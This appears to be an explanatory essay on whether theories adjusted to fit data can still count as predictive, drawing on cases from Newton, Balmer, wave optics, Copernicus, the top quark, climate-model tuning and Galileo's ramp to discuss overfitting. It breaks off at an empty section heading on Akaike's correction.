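# Can a theory adjusted after the fact still predict? Overfitting and accommodation in physics and other sciences

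## What it means to adjust a theory and what it means to predict

Scientists often adjust a theory after seeing the results it has to explain, changing the value of a parameter or adding an assumption until the theory agrees with the measurements. Philosophers of science call this accommodation and contrast it with prediction, in which a theory agrees with data that nobody used in making it. Since the early nineteenth century they have argued over whether predicted data support a theory more strongly than accommodated data do. Statisticians study a related problem called overfitting, in which a formula follows its data so closely, including accidental errors, that it does badly on new data.

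### Newton's speed of sound

Isaac Newton calculated the speed of sound from the pressure and density of air. By the second edition of his *Principia*, his figure was 979 feet per second. Experiments, especially those of John Flamsteed and Edmund Halley, convinced him that this was too low (Finn, 1964, *Laplace and the Speed of Sound*). The better measurements gave about 1,142. Newton had treated the particles of air as if they had no thickness. He now gave them a diameter of about a tenth of the distance between their centres, and supposed that sound crosses the solid part instantly. A wave then spends time on only nine tenths of its path, and 979 divided by 0.9 is 1,088. He suggested that water vapour in the air would add another twentieth, which brings the figure to 1,142.

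The adjustments made Newton's theory match the measured speed of sound. The historian Richard Westfall, quoted in Acoustics Today (2009), thought the step about the particles "nothing short of deliberate fraud". Whewell, the nineteenth-century Cambridge historian and philosopher of science, was gentler and judged Newton's explanations inadequate. Whatever Newton's motives, he could no longer use the measured speed to test his theory, because if the experimenters had found 1,120 feet per second, a smaller allowance for vapour would have produced that figure.

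The adjusted theory still made a testable prediction of its own. If air is compressed to twice its density without being warmed, its particles sit closer together, their thickness takes up about an eighth of the sound's path instead of a tenth, and sound should travel about three per cent faster. Newton's original formula gives no change, because pressure and density rise together. The adjusted theory's prediction is false, since the speed of sound in air at a fixed temperature hardly depends on density.

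The gap remained for about a century. Newton had assumed a constant temperature, but Laplace pointed out that a sound wave heats the air as it compresses it, and that the heat makes the air springier. His correction multiplies Newton's speed by the square root of the ratio of the heat needed to warm air by one degree at constant pressure to the heat needed at constant volume. That ratio is about 1.4 and its square root about 1.18, which raises Newton's 979 feet per second to roughly 1,160. Laplace knew which discrepancy he wanted to remove, but he did not need the speed of sound to determine the size of his correction, since physicists could get the ratio from experiments on heat.

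A core theory is the set of general claims that stay fixed while the details change. In Newton's theory of sound, the core is the claim that sound is a wave of compression in an elastic medium. An auxiliary hypothesis is an added assumption needed to get a testable result from the core theory, such as Newton's assumption that air contains solid particles. A free parameter is a number that the core theory leaves open and that scientists set from data. The ratio of a particle's diameter to its spacing could have been a free parameter, because Newton argued for his figure from the density of water but had not measured a particle. The philosopher Imre Lakatos made the same distinction between core and auxiliary hypotheses in 1970, when he described research programmes as a "hard core" inside a "protective belt" of adjustable hypotheses.

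### Known already, or used already

In ordinary speech a prediction comes before the event. Karl Popper and, following him, Lakatos at first kept that sense and counted a result as novel only if nobody knew it when the theorist constructed the theory. Philosophers have since dropped this temporal criterion because, as Barnes puts it in *The Paradox of Predictivism*, the force of evidence cannot depend on the date of its discovery. The criterion would also exclude successes that Carrier lists in *On Novel Facts*, including Newton's derivation of Kepler's laws, Bohr's explanation of the spectral lines of hydrogen, and Einstein's account of the slow drift in Mercury's orbit. Astronomers had known about the drift for decades, but on the usual telling Einstein did not use it in building general relativity.

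In 1973 Elie Zahar, a follower of Lakatos, proposed instead that a fact is novel for a hypothesis if it was not part of the "problem-situation" that guided the theorist in framing that hypothesis. John Worrall later put the rule more bluntly: "one can't use the same fact twice", first to build a theory and then to support it. The two rules are not quite equivalent. Laplace was trying to explain the speed of sound, so by Zahar's rule it was not novel for him. But he did not use its measured value to set any number in his theory, so by Worrall's rule it arguably counts as support. Michael Gardner distinguished the two ideas in 1982 as "problem-novelty" and "use-novelty".

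The view that prediction depends on whether the data were used to build the theory has prevailed. Dellsén's *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction* says that a hypothesis predicts data if it fits them without having been designed to, and accommodates them if it fits them because it was designed to. It doesn't matter whether anyone already knew the data. A theory can even accommodate data that no one has observed. Carrier cites a case from Campbell and Vinci in which a theorist builds a theory to explain a fact that a rival theory implies but that has not yet been observed. When the fact is later observed, it still counts as an accommodation.

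Douglas and Magnus point out in *State of the field* that this gain in accuracy brings a practical difficulty. Anyone can look up a date, but it may be very hard to establish which facts a scientist used to build a theory. Carrier's example is the origin of Lavoisier's oxygen theory. Historians have traced it to gases bubbling out of heated metal compounds, diamonds disappearing under strong heat, metals gaining weight when roasted, the composition of acids, and a general theory of gases. In each account, Lavoisier used different facts to build the theory, which leaves a different set to support it.

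One solution is to ask which facts anyone would have needed to arrive at the theory, whatever the theorist had in mind. This works well for free parameters. If the core theory leaves a number open, someone has to take it from data, and it is usually clear which data. Carrier complains that the method settles few other cases in the history of science, and he seems right. That is one reason why parameter fitting is the best place to study accommodation in detail.

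### Three questions that are easy to run together

When scientists have adjusted a theory to some data, one can ask:

- whether the adjusted theory has any consequences beyond those data;
- whether those data count in its favour;
- whether it will be accurate on fresh data, meaning data that played no part in building, adjusting or choosing it.

People who distrust an adjusted theory often confuse these questions, but the answers vary independently, as a few small examples show.

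In 1885 the Swiss schoolteacher Johann Balmer found a formula for the wavelengths of four lines in hydrogen's spectrum, which Anders Ångström had measured precisely. The formula multiplies a single number, *h* = 3645.6 (in ten-millionths of a millimetre), by *m*²/(*m*² − 4), with *m* equal to 3, 4, 5 and 6. Balmer had chosen both the value of *h* and the form of the formula to fit these four lines, so their close agreement with it was accommodation. For *m* = 7 the formula gives 3969.65, and Balmer wrote that he knew of no such line. His colleague Eduard Hagenbach told him that Hermann Vogel and William Huggins had already measured it and others beyond it. Vogel's value for this fifth line was 3969, and for the next four, up to *m* = 11, the formula was within a tenth of one per cent of the published values. Although these measurements were years old, they were fresh data for the formula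 because Balmer had not used them to construct it.

Barnes borrows an example from the philosopher Deborah Mayo in which someone calculates a class's average test score from every student's score. The scores are the fitted data, and they all but prove the claim about the average, but that claim has no consequences for anyone outside the class. Measuring a desk falls somewhere between Balmer's case and the class average. In an example of Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober's that Douglas and Magnus discuss, a woman reads 150 centimetres off a tape measure and concludes that her desk is between 149 and 151 centimetres wide. Her conclusion is well supported even though she reached it after measuring, and the next person to measure the desk will agree with her.

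A polynomial of degree nine or less can be fitted exactly to any ten points on a graph, provided no two are directly above each other. The curve makes definite new predictions between the points and beyond the last of them, but its exact fit is no evidence for it, since such a curve exists for any ten points. If the measurements contain errors, the curve bends to follow the errors and will usually predict the next measurement poorly.

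A theory can predict new data accurately and still be false. For centuries, astronomers correctly predicted eclipses using epicycles, the circles upon circles in the ancient model of the heavens, even though that model is wrong.

These cases bear on predictivism, the view that data support a theory more when it predicts them than when it accommodates them. On the most extreme version, accommodated data give no support at all. The class average is a counterexample to this, and Dellsén has an argument against it that applies to more ordinary science. Suppose a theory has predicted a long series of results, and its supporters then modify it to fit one more result while keeping its fit with the rest. Because they designed the new version to agree with all the results, the extreme view implies that nothing supports it, while the older and less adequate version keeps all its support. Hardly anyone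 now accepts the extreme view, but there is still dispute about whether accommodated data support a theory less than predicted data do, and if so why.

### How the dispute began

The argument started over what eighteenth- and nineteenth-century writers called the method of hypothesis. One supposes an unobserved cause, deduces its consequences, and takes their agreement with known facts as a reason to believe in the cause. Newton had publicly rejected such reasoning, but the physician David Hartley defended it. In *Observations on Man* (1749), he proposed that a vibrating "subtle fluid" filled the nerves, and used it to explain sleep, memory, taste, paralysis and much else. Barnes reports that Hartley's critics objected that, with suitable repairs, one could also reconcile Descartes's physics, Galen's physiology and Ptolemy's astronomy with all the known facts.

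The wave theory of light made the method respectable again. Light waves were as unobservable as Hartley's fluid, but in 1819 Siméon Poisson, a judge in a French Academy competition, deduced from Augustin Fresnel's wave theory that the shadow of a small disc should have a bright spot at its centre. This seemed absurd, yet François Arago tested it and found the spot. John Herschel and William Whewell concluded that correctly predicting something nobody had observed can justify belief in a hypothesis about unobservable things.

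Whewell ranked such successes in *The Philosophy of the Inductive Sciences*. At the least, he thought, a hypothesis should yield further cases of the kind that suggested it, and it "makes no difference" to this rule whether the cases lie in the past or the future. The evidence is much stronger when a hypothesis framed for one class of facts also accounts for a quite different class that its author had not contemplated, which Whewell called the consilience of inductions. One of his examples was Thomas Young's work on light. Young calculated the length of a light wave from the fringes at the edges of shadows, and the result nearly agreed with the length he had calculated from the colours of thin films. Whewell knew of no false hypothesis that had ever passed such a test, though he knew plenty that had survived by adjustment. Defenders of the theory that light consists of particles had added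 a new device for each new phenomenon. Whewell compared such a theory to a machine and wrote of its parts: "They hold together only while he presses them." Carrier notes that Whewell's emphasis on facts the author had not considered is already close to Zahar's criterion.

In *A System of Logic* (1843), John Stuart Mill wrote that successful predictions impress "the ignorant vulgar" but should carry little weight with scientists. He considered hypotheses indispensable as guides to investigation, but he objected to treating their success as proof. If light obeys the laws of an elastic fluid in every respect known so far, it is unsurprising that it obeys them in one more. This shows only that light and elastic fluids share some laws. Gravity and illumination both weaken with the square of the distance, but nobody infers that they work by the same mechanism.

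Whewell answered with the example of an inscription. If someone copies a long line of letters with the last half-dozen hidden, guesses those, and turns out to be right, Whewell argued, he has surely understood the text. Mill replied that the evidence for the reading came from the visible letters. Even a mistaken reading that made sense of all of them would probably fit the few that remained, as it would if the author had written the text to have a double meaning.

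Mill's reply is strong where the new facts resemble the old, and Whewell's admission about epicycles and eclipses supports it. It is weaker against consilience, because there is no evident reason why a wrong theory that happens to fit the fringes of shadows should also fit the colours of thin films. Both men were partly vindicated about light, since physicists kept Fresnel's laws but in the twentieth century gave up the elastic ether in which his waves were supposed to travel.

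In *Conjectures and Refutations*, Popper (1962) recalls that his friends in Vienna in 1919 admired the theories of Marx, Freud and Alfred Adler, above all for how much they explained. He once told Adler about a child whose case did not seem to him to fit Adler's theory of inferiority feelings. Adler explained it at once, without having seen the child, and cited his thousandfold experience. Popper replied that he supposed the experience was now thousand-and-one-fold. He also imagined one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who gives his life trying to save it. A Freudian can explain the first by repression and the second by sublimation, and an Adlerian can explain both by a need to overcome inferiority feelings. Popper concluded that the many confirmations of these two theories were worthless, because no behaviour could count against either of them.

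Popper's contrasting example was Einstein's theory of gravitation, which implied that starlight bends as it passes near the sun, so stars near the eclipsed sun should appear shifted away from it. Arthur Eddington's expedition photographed the 1919 eclipse and found the shift. Popper held that physicists would have had to give up the theory if the shift had been absent. He called this exposure to refutation falsifiability and took it as the mark of a scientific theory. He thought a theory was better the more possible results it ruled out. Whewell had seen a successful prediction as a sign of truth, but Popper denied that any success could make a theory even probable, and he valued a prediction for the risk its makers took. He also objected to rescuing theories from refutation with ad hoc assumptions.

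His standard applies most directly to whether a theory has consequences at all, and Balmer's formula meets it very well. Before Balmer fixed the constant *h*, the formula was compatible with many sets of wavelengths. Once he had fixed it from hydrogen's four visible lines, the formula allowed only one wavelength for each further line.

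## What fitting a parameter uses up and what it leaves to be tested

A measurement that scientists use to set a free parameter cannot also test the core theory, because a different result would only have changed the parameter's value. Once the parameter is set, however, the theory makes definite predictions about every other experiment whose outcome depends on it, and any of those predictions can fail.

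### One wavelength and two experiments

Worrall (2006), in *Theory-Confirmation and History*, illustrates this with the wave theory of light. The core theory is that light consists of waves. It does not give the length of the waves in any particular kind of light, such as the yellow light of a sodium lamp, so a physicist has to get that number from an experiment. In the two-slit experiment, light passes through two narrow parallel slits and forms evenly spaced bright and dark bands, called fringes, on a screen. A bright fringe appears wherever the waves from the two slits arrive in step. For the first bright fringe to the side of the central one, this means that one path is longer than the other by exactly one wavelength, and geometry then gives

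λ = *dX* / √(*X*² + *D*²)

where λ is the wavelength, *d* the distance between the slits, *X* the distance from the central fringe to the next, and *D* the distance from the slits to the screen.

Suppose the slits are 0.5 millimetres apart, the screen is one metre away and the fringes are 1.178 millimetres apart. *X* is so small compared with *D* that the square root is almost exactly one metre. The wavelength is therefore 0.5 × 1.178 / 1000 = 0.000589 millimetres, or 589 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre). If the fringes had been 1.3 millimetres apart, the same calculation would have given 650 nanometres, and the wave theory would have fitted just as well.

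The physicist now replaces the two slits with a single slit 0.1 millimetres wide. According to the wave theory, the first dark band should lie about *D*λ/*a* from the centre of the screen, where *a* is the width of the slit. With λ at 589 nanometres, that distance is 5.89 millimetres. The physicist has no number left to adjust, so if the band appears at 7 millimetres, the wave theory or one of the measurements is wrong.

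Dividing the single-slit formula by the two-slit formula removes the wavelength and leaves *d*/*a*, which is 5 for these slits. So even before the wavelength is fitted, the wave theory implies that the dark band lies five times as far out as the first fringe, for light of any colour. Fitting the wavelength uses only one distance from the two-slit pattern. The theory can then be tested against the second and third fringes, which must lie at 2.356 and 3.534 millimetres.

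The order of the experiments doesn't matter. Worrall imagines a second physicist who gets the wavelength from the single slit and uses it to predict the two-slit fringes. Each physicist uses one result to set the parameter, which leaves the other result as a test.

### Support for one version and support for the core

Worrall uses this case to separate two kinds of support. The two-slit measurement gives someone who already accepts that light is a wave conclusive reason to accept the version of the theory with a wavelength of 589 nanometres, but it gives a doubter no reason to accept that light is a wave. Worrall calls this conditional confirmation, because the data support a specific version of the theory only if one already accepts the core theory. Unconditional confirmation also supports the core theory itself, as the single-slit result does.

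Conditional confirmation is very easy to get. Worrall's example is a creationist who holds that God made the world in 4004 BC and, when shown fossils, adds that God put patterns resembling skeletons into the rocks. The fossils are then an excellent reason to prefer this version of creationism to the others, just as the fringes are a reason to prefer 589 nanometres to 650, but they are no reason to accept creationism itself. Physicists had other evidence for the wave theory, so they could accept the wavelength outright.

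A theory with only conditional support can gain the stronger kind by predicting something else. Fresnel and Arago found that the two-slit fringes disappear when the light from one slit vibrates at right angles to the light from the other. Wave theorists had supposed that light vibrates along its direction of travel, but they now concluded that it vibrates across it. The result gave people who rejected waves no reason to accept them, because wave theorists had revised the theory to fit it. William Rowan Hamilton then deduced from the revised theory how light should behave in certain crystals, and Humphrey Lloyd confirmed the prediction by experiment. That success supported the wave theory as a whole.

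The philosopher Alan Musgrave objected that such earlier accounts made support depend on biography. If one scientist takes a number from the data and another reaches the same number without them, the same theory seems to have different support for each of them. Worrall replies that what matters is whether the core theory supplies a reason for the number. A physicist who guessed 589 nanometres by luck would not have shown that the wave theory implies it, so the guess would not make the fringes support the theory. If the theory did contain such a reason, the fringes would support the core even if the physicist had overlooked it.

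### Can fitted data support anything?

The null support thesis is the extreme form of predictivism, on which accommodated data give no support at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) quotes Ronald Giere's 1984 argument for it. Giere wrote that facts used to construct a hypothesis "had no chance of refuting the hypothesis", so their agreement with it is no evidence that it is true.

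Howson (1990), in *Fitting your theory to the facts*, answered that a hypothesis has a fixed content, however anyone arrived at it, and a given fact either contradicts it or does not. The outcome of the experiment, however, might well have been different. For sodium light, a spacing of 1.3 millimetres would have contradicted the claim that the wavelength is 589 nanometres. Giere could reply that nobody would then have made that claim. This is a good reply if the question is whether light is a wave, but it does not show that the measurement fails to support a wavelength of 589 nanometres.

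Howson's example is an urn containing black and white tickets in an unknown proportion. Suppose someone draws 1,000 tickets, putting each back before drawing the next, and 620 are black. Standard statistics then gives the hypothesis that between 59 and 65 per cent of the tickets are black. This hypothesis comes entirely from the data, and the data support it strongly. As Worrall points out, the count gives no support to the background assumption that the proportion in the urn stays the same. But the order of the draws could test that assumption. If 450 of the first 500 tickets were black and only 170 of the last 500, the total would still be 620, and one would suspect that somebody was changing the tickets.

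Mayo traced the error in Giere's argument to the phrase "no matter what". In her example, a class average calculated from the students' scores is bound to fit those scores, whatever they are, but a wrong average would not fit them. Giere's conclusion requires that the fit would occur even if the hypothesis were false, and he had shown only that it would occur whatever the data were.

Mayo (2019), in *Severe Testing*, requires evidence to come from a severe test, which a conjecture passes only if it would probably have been refuted had it been false. Mayo (1996), in *Severe Tests and Novel Evidence*, illustrates this with the bombing of the World Trade Center in February 1993. Within a day, nineteen callers had claimed responsibility, all after the first news reports, and their claims carried little weight. Within a week, investigators had used an identification number on a piece of the wrecked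 truck to trace the man who had rented it. Both the callers and the investigators started from known facts and filled in the culprit's name. But anyone can make a telephone call, guilty or not, whereas the number would hardly have led to that man if someone else had rented the truck. By the same standard, Mayo rejects correlations that a researcher finds by searching through a great many possibilities, because some would turn up by chance.

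Worrall thinks that Mayo stretches the word "test". He says that adding up the scores demonstrates the average, and that no possible sum could have counted against it. He also asks what it could mean to give a probability that the average would have passed if it were false, when it could not have been false. *Use-Novelty, Severity and a Systematic Neglect of Relevant Alternatives* makes this difficulty precise by calculating that a hypothesis certain to pass is also certain to pass in the cases where it is false, unless there are no such cases.

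The urn is a better example for Mayo than the class average because the urn estimate can be wrong. Mayo (2008), in *How to Discount Double-Counting When It Counts*, describes such inferences as applying a rule that turns any data into a hypothesis that fits them. We can then ask how often the rule would produce a false hypothesis. The urn rule always gives a range that includes the sample proportion, but with the usual margin the range misses the true proportion only about one time in twenty.

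Worrall makes the same point with sodium light. If light were not a wave, the wave theory with a wavelength of 589 nanometres would be false, and it would still match the fringes from which the physicist calculated that wavelength. This is correct, but the theory could also be false because light is a wave with a different wavelength. If the wavelength were 650 nanometres, the fringes would have been 1.3 millimetres apart, which would have ruled out 589. The two-slit measurement is therefore a severe test of the wavelength, but not of the claim that light is a wave.

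### Ptolemy, Copernicus and Kepler

The planets usually drift eastward against the stars, but about every 26 months Mars stops, moves westward for some weeks and then turns east again. Ptolemy, an astronomer in second-century Alexandria, placed the Earth at rest in the middle and explained the backward motion by having each planet ride on a small circle, the epicycle, whose centre moves round a larger one. Astronomers took the epicycle's relative size and speed from the backward motions themselves, so those motions confirmed the epicycle only conditionally. The epicycle also implies that a planet is nearest the Earth, and therefore brightest, when it is moving backwards. That is true, but Worrall knows of no follower of Ptolemy who noticed it.

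In Copernicus's theory of 1543, the Earth travels round the Sun on a smaller orbit than Mars and moves faster. Each time the Earth overtakes Mars, Mars seems to go backwards, as a slower car does when seen from one that is passing it. This backward motion follows from the core theory with hardly any extra assumptions. Worrall counts this as a second way for a result to give a theory unconditional support, even if astronomers have known the result for centuries. The theory must still assume that nothing hides the effect, such as an epicycle of Mars that begins to turn only when the Earth passes, but nobody would have any reason to believe in such an epicycle. Copernicus also needed epicycles to get the exact positions of the planets, and he had to set their sizes by hand.

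In 79 years, Mars goes round the sky very nearly 42 times and moves backwards 37 times, and 42 + 37 = 79. Jupiter goes round about 6 times and moves backwards 65 times in 71 years, and Saturn's figures are about 2 and 57 in 59 years, so the two counts again add up to the number of years. Ptolemy could reproduce these sums by choosing a suitable speed for each epicycle, but nothing in the claim that the Earth stands still requires them. Copernicus's theory does require them, because a planet moves backwards once each time the Earth laps it, and the number of laps is the number of the Earth's circuits minus the number of the planet's. Astronomers can therefore calculate the length of the Earth's year separately from the motions of Mars, Jupiter and Saturn, and the three results agree.

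The philosopher Malcolm Forster has made agreement of this kind, between independent measurements of one quantity, central to his account of how evidence supports theories. Johannes Kepler supplied a more striking case. He replaced the circles with ellipses, and still had to take the size and shape of each planet's ellipse from observation. But his third law, published in 1619, connects the planets with one another. If one divides the cube of a planet's average distance from the Sun by the square of the time it takes to go round, the answer is the same for all of them. With distances in units of the Earth's distance and times in years, the Earth's own figures set this constant at 1, and the cube and the square should then be equal for every other planet. Modern figures bear this out:

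| Planet | Distance | Period | Distance cubed | Period squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 3.54 | 3.54 |
| Jupiter | 5.203 | 11.86 | 140.9 | 140.7 |
| Saturn | 9.537 | 29.46 | 867 | 868 |

Unlike Kepler's theory, Newton's gave a convincing reason why the constant should be the same for all the planets. In Newton's theory the constant depends on the mass of the Sun, which can be calculated separately from each planet's orbit. Newton also compared the fall of a stone with the motion of the Moon. The Moon is about 60 times as far from the centre of the Earth as the stone is, and its acceleration towards the Earth is about 3,600 (60 squared) times smaller. So the stone and the Moon give the same value for the mass of the Earth, which is a good example of what Whewell meant by consilience.

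Such agreement is strong evidence because it would be unlikely if the theory were wrong. Suppose the two experiments on sodium light were unconnected, and the wavelength calculated from the single slit was equally likely to fall anywhere in the visible range, from 400 to 700 nanometres. The chance of its landing within 6 nanometres of 589 would be 12 in 300, or one in 25. With a third unconnected experiment and the same margin, the chance that both would agree with the first would be one in 625. This calculation assumes that the measurements do not share an error. If the physicist misjudged the distance to the screen by two per cent in both experiments, both wavelengths would be wrong by two per cent and would still agree.

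The agreement also supports any rival theory that implies it. In Tycho Brahe's theory, the Sun goes round a stationary Earth and the other planets go round the Sun. This theory gives the same sums for Mars, Jupiter and Saturn as Copernicus's, so the sums are evidence that these planets circle the Sun but not that the Earth does.

### The mass of the top quark

In the 1990s, particle physicists measured the mass of the top quark in two independent ways. Their main theory, the Standard Model, required this particle before anyone had detected it, but left its mass as a free parameter. The theory does fix how the top quark affects other particles. A simple formula in the theory relates the masses of the W and Z bosons, which carry the weak force responsible for some kinds of radioactivity. The top quark alters that formula slightly, by an amount that grows with the square of its mass. For a top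 quark mass of 175 GeV (a proton's is a little under 1 GeV), the change is about one per cent.

Experiments at CERN, near Geneva, and at Stanford had measured the Z boson precisely enough to detect so small an effect. By 1994 physicists had calculated from these and related measurements that the top quark's mass should be about 178 GeV, give or take roughly 20. Much of the uncertainty came from the unknown mass of another undiscovered particle, the Higgs boson, which also affects the result, though much more weakly. In 1995 the two teams at Fermilab, near Chicago, announced that they had produced top quarks in collisions. One team, CDF, put the mass at about 176 GeV with an uncertainty of 13, and the other, DØ, put it at 199 GeV with an uncertainty of 30.

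Physicists had fitted the top quark's mass to measurements of the Z boson, and if those measurements had come out differently, the fit could have given a heavier or lighter quark. The Fermilab results could have disagreed with the fitted mass. A top quark of 300 GeV would have meant that something was missing from the Standard Model or wrong with it.

### Climate models tuned to the past

The sodium wavelength and the top quark are cases with one free number and a clean second measurement, whereas climate models have many adjustable numbers and only one climate history to compare them with. These computer simulations of the atmosphere and oceans use formulas to represent clouds and other processes that are too small or too poorly understood to simulate directly. Modellers adjust numbers in the formulas until the results resemble observations, a process called tuning or calibration. Among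 the least certain quantities is the cooling effect of aerosols, tiny particles, many of them from burning fuel, that reflect sunlight and alter clouds. Modellers often estimate this effect by finding the value that makes a simulation match past temperatures.

Steele and Werndl (2013), in *Climate Models, Calibration, and Confirmation*, argue that an observation used to tune a model can also add to confidence in it, which many climate scientists deny. They compare two formulas, *y* = α*t* + β and *y* = α*t*² + β, in which α and β can each be 1, 2, 3 or 4, giving sixteen versions of each formula, and the observations contain random errors. Suppose that the typical error is 1 and that the observations at times 1, 2 and 3 are 3, 5 and 7. The best straight line has α = 2 and β = 1, so the data have set its parameters. The same data also favour the straight-line formula over the curved one. If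 all sixteen versions of each formula are equally likely beforehand, the average probability of these observations is about 250 times as high for the straight lines as for the curves.

This is consistent with the two-slit experiment. There a single distance set a single number, and any distance could have been fitted, whereas a straight line generally cannot pass through three points chosen at random. Worrall argues that in such cases some of the data fix the parameters and the rest test the core theory. Steele and Werndl reply that this division wastes information, because every observation bears on both the parameters and the theory. Both sides agree that the data support the straight line here, but they disagree about how to describe that support.

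Steele and Werndl find the same reasoning in published climate research. In 2002 Harvey and Kaufmann compared simulations that included only human influences with simulations that also included natural ones. They used past temperatures to choose among values for the aerosol effect and for climate sensitivity, the warming that follows from a doubling of carbon dioxide. The best-fitting simulations all included natural influences, and in them aerosols cancelled no more than 1.5 watts of heating per square metre. The same temperature records had narrowed the range for the aerosol effect and counted against the model with only human influences.

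Frisch (2014), in *A Philosopher's Look at Model-Tuning*, defends the scientists' caution. He argues that successful predictions confirm a climate model more than accommodated data do, because they can be a sign of good features that are hard to detect in any other way. This is a weak form of predictivism, in which prediction matters as evidence of those features. It suits climate models well, since nobody can tell by inspecting one whether it matches the past for the right reasons.

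Two models can match past warming equally well and still predict different future warming. Suppose, using invented round numbers, that greenhouse gases have added 2.5 watts of heating per square metre. A model in which the planet warms by 0.5 degrees for each watt, and aerosols cancel 0.5 watts, gives one degree of warming. So does a model with 0.8 degrees for each watt and aerosols that cancel 1.25 watts. If the greenhouse heating then doubles and the aerosols stay the same, the first model gives 2.25 degrees of warming and the second gives 3. The past average temperature cannot show which model is better, however carefully one calculates the probabilities, because an error in the warming per watt can offset an error in the aerosol cooling. Steele and Werndl's argument applies to data that are more probable under one model than another, but these two models give the same past warming.

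How closely modellers tune to past warming is in dispute. RealClimate (2016) quotes the climate scientist Isaac Held as saying it was fair to say that all models had done it, and objects that warming over the twentieth century in one large collection of simulations ranged from 0.25 to 1.17 degrees, too wide a spread for precise tuning. But modellers could have been guided by the record without tuning to it precisely, which makes it difficult to find fresh data. *Estimating Climate Sensitivity Using Bayesian Model Averaging for CMIP Models* (2026) weights 37 climate models by how well they fit observed temperatures. In one check, the weights were based on the years 2016 to 2024, and the weighted combination reproduced the warming from 1960 to 2014 well. The weights had not been fitted to those earlier years, but the people who built the 37 models already knew how much warming had occurred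 in them.

Other observations can expose compensating errors. *ClimateBench v2.0* (2026), a set of tests for climate models, uses overall warming since 1950 only to flag models inconsistent with it, not to rank them. It also checks whether a model reproduces the brief disturbance after Mount Pinatubo erupted in 1991 and the period when aerosols held back warming in the northern hemisphere relative to the southern. The second check could separate the two invented models. Most aerosols from human activity are in the north, so the model with the stronger aerosol effect should show a larger difference between the hemispheres.

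## How fitting the noise makes a theory predict worse

Each measurement is the sum of a pattern, which will appear again in later measurements, and an error, which will not. Scientists can see only the sum, so when they adjust a theory's parameters to agree with the data as closely as possible, they match some of the errors along with the pattern. Each extra parameter lets them match more of the errors. This improves the agreement with the existing data but does not help predict new measurements, because the old errors are unrelated to them.

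In *Simplicity in Model Selection* (2012), the philosopher John Norton gives the example of a bus that arrives at 11:58, 12:04 and 12:02 on three successive days. The theory that it comes at about noon is off by a few minutes each time. The theory that the arrival times repeat in a three-day cycle fits perfectly and predicts 11:58 for the fourth day, but three arrivals give no reason to believe in a cycle.

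### Galileo's seven measurements

In 1608 Galileo released a ball from different heights on a sloping ramp and measured how far it travelled horizontally after leaving the end. In *Ockham's Razor and Bayesian Analysis* (1992), the astronomer William Jefferys and the statistician James Berger fitted two formulas to seven of his results. The quadratic uses the height and its square and has three free parameters. The sixth-degree polynomial uses every power of the height up to the sixth and has seven. The table also has a column for the law of motion that applies to this ramp. The figures are in punti, each a little under a millimetre.

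| Height | Measured distance | Quadratic | Sixth-degree | Law of motion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 253 | 267 | 253 | 256 |
| 200 | 337 | 328 | 337 | 337 |
| 300 | 395 | 381 | 395 | 392 |
| 450 | 451 | 449 | 451 | 451 |
| 600 | 495 | 501 | 495 | 494 |
| 800 | 534 | 547 | 534 | 538 |
| 1,000 | 573 | 565 | 573 | 571 |
| 1,200 | none | 555 | 1,061 | 599 |

The sixth-degree curve passes through all seven points, but it predicts a distance of 1,061 punti for a height of 1,200, nearly twice the distance for a height of 1,000. The quadratic misses the measurements by up to 14 punti, but its prediction for 1,200 is far more plausible.

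The sixth-degree curve predicts so badly because it magnifies small errors in the data. If Galileo had recorded a distance of 396 instead of 395 for the height of 300, the curve's prediction for 1,200 would have risen from 1,061 to 1,187. The same change would have moved the quadratic's prediction by about a third of a punto.

Jefferys and Berger thought that the quadratic extrapolated reasonably well. Dickey and Arnold (1995), in *Teaching Statistics with Data of Historic Significance*, point out that any quadratic of this shape reaches a maximum and then falls. With the coefficients that Loi, Aloisio and colleagues (2024) give in their guide to a statistics textbook, the maximum comes at a height of about 1,030, just beyond Galileo's last measurement, and a ball released from about 2,300 would drop straight to the floor. Jefferys and Berger themselves published a correction with the right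 law, which can be written

*H* = *AD*² / (1 − *D*/*L*)

where *H* is the height, *D* the distance, *A* a constant and *L* a limit that the ball can approach but never pass, because it cannot land beyond the point where the line of the ramp would meet the floor. Dickey and Arnold estimated *L* at 888 punti. The sixth-degree prediction of 1,061 is therefore physically impossible. The correct law has only two free parameters, and it fits better than the quadratic does with three.

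### What each parameter costs

Suppose someone weighs a stone ten times, and the average square of the weighing errors is *s*². The best estimate of the weight is the mean of the ten readings, which has its own error, whose square averages *s*²/10. A new reading will differ from the mean because of both its own error and the mean's error, so the squared difference averages *s*²(1 + 1/10). The ten old readings determined the mean, so they lie closer to it than to the true weight, and their squared differences from it average *s*²(1 − 1/10).

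The mean is a fit with one parameter. Least squares, the usual way to fit a formula with several, chooses the values that make the total squared miss as small as possible. If the formula has *k* parameters, the number of measurements is *n*, and some setting of the parameters gives the true pattern, the results are

- *s*²(1 − *k*/*n*) on the fitted data;
- *s*²(1 + *k*/*n*) on new measurements at the same points.

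For ten measurements with *s*² = 1, and a pattern that two parameters are enough to describe, this gives:

| Free parameters | Average squared miss on the fitted data | Average squared miss on new measurements |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 8 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 0 | 2 |

With ten parameters the curve goes through every point, so it reproduces every error. A new measurement differs from the curve because of two errors, the old one and its own, so the average squared difference is 2. Ranking the formulas by how well they fit the old points would have reversed their order by how well they predict new ones.

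The gap between the two columns is 2*ks*²/*n*. Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024), in *Revisiting Optimism and Model Complexity in the Wake of Overparameterized Machine Learning*, trace it to a general theorem of the statistician Bradley Efron. The theorem shows that the gap depends on how strongly each measured value pulls the fitted value at that point towards it. They also consider measurements at new points, which are usually what a scientist wants to predict. If the new points come from the same bell-shaped distribution as the old ones, the average squared miss is *s*²(1 + *k*/(*n* − *k* − 1)). With two parameters that is about 1.3, and with eight it is 9. These formulas do not cover models with more parameters than data, some of which predict well.

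Too few parameters also make predictions worse, because the formula misses part of the pattern, and the average square of that miss adds to the error. Each extra parameter adds *s*²/*n* to the error on new measurements at the same points, which is 0.1 in the table. Including a parameter therefore improves the predictions only if leaving it out would add more than 0.1. A parameter for a real but very small effect can make predictions worse, because there are too few data to estimate it well.

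### Akaike's correction

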